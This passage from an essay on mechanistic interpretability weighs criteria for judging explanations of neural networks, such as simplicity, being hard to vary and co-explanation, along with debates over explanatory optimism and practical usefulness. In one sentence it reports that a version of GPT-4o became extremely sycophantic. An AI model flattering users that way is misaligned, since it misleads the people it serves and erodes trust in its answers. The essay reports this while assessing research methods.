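Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. The last of these limits how far a researcher can rescue a failing explanation by adding exceptions. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change would raise the score. If both are measured in bits, an exception that makes the data twice as probable gains one bit. If the exception takes ten bits to state, the explanation is better without it. Adding it would improve the fit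 to known results, but probably by describing chance features of those results.

Simplicity helps for a similar reason. An explanation with few adjustable parts can fit fewer possible results, so a good fit is less likely to be luck. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and that the field has not settled on one. In the hand-built XOR network, ranking explanations by neuron count leaves the two smallest circuits tied, and places both above the correct explanation, which includes all four neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a related example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so no even-handed preference for simplicity can separate them.

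Co-explanation is the logarithm of Shogenji's coherence measure, with every probability calculated assuming the explanation is true. Like coherence, it can give the higher score to the worse of two explanations when used alone. Suppose a coin lands heads twice. One explanation is that the coin has the same face on both sides, with heads and tails equally likely to be that face. The probability of heads is then 0.5 for each toss and also 0.5 for both together, which gives a co-explanation score of one bit. A second explanation, that both faces are heads, makes the result certain but scores zero because it already explains each toss perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by treating co-explanation as one component of accuracy, and the second explanation is more accurate overall.

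They conclude that current interpretability methods often neglect simplicity, which seems to conflict with the view that researchers favour tidy explanations. Both can be true if people summarise a complicated explanation with a simple one. The IOI recipe takes one sentence to state, but the circuit behind it has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely. A reader who remembers only the recipe has a simpler explanation than the one the evidence supports.

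### Whether there is a short explanation to find

Sceptics and defenders disagree most deeply about what networks contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in their earlier paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities in the world, and that its internal steps amount to an explanation researchers can extract. They accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. They also propose "explanatory optimism", which in its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They offer no argument for this conjecture, though they think the field cannot succeed without it.

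Explanatory optimism is compatible with long explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine people who have plenty of time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a model can be explained in a paragraph. Both pairs could be right if networks can be understood, but only through explanations far longer than researchers like to publish. In that case, a tidy account of a complicated behaviour would usually be a summary at best, and its tidiness would be a reason to ask what it leaves out.

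Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By this standard, a simple, high-level explanation can be legitimate even if a more detailed one exists, but an explanation at any level can still be false if it wrongly predicts what an intervention will do.

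### Judging explanations by their use

Practical usefulness could provide some of the outside checking that the field lacks. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field partly for its usefulness, noting that a method for examining image classifiers helped researchers build a leading one in 2013 and that the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of later language models. Potts also thinks sceptics give up too easily, since networks are deterministic systems that people built, and biologists study harder subjects without being put off.

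Potts concedes a good deal to the sceptics. He wants researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off their methods. In August 2025 he said he had no success story to point to in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or fix the problem.

Usefulness is an imperfect test of truth, since ROME can edit a fact without showing where the model stores it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a practical benchmark can also mislead if researchers don't compare the results with a suitable baseline. With a baseline, such tests can provide evidence against a method that researchers find attractive. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are meant to produce a list of separate, nameable concepts, which is about as tidy as an explanation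 of a network can be. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the method did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind still gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.
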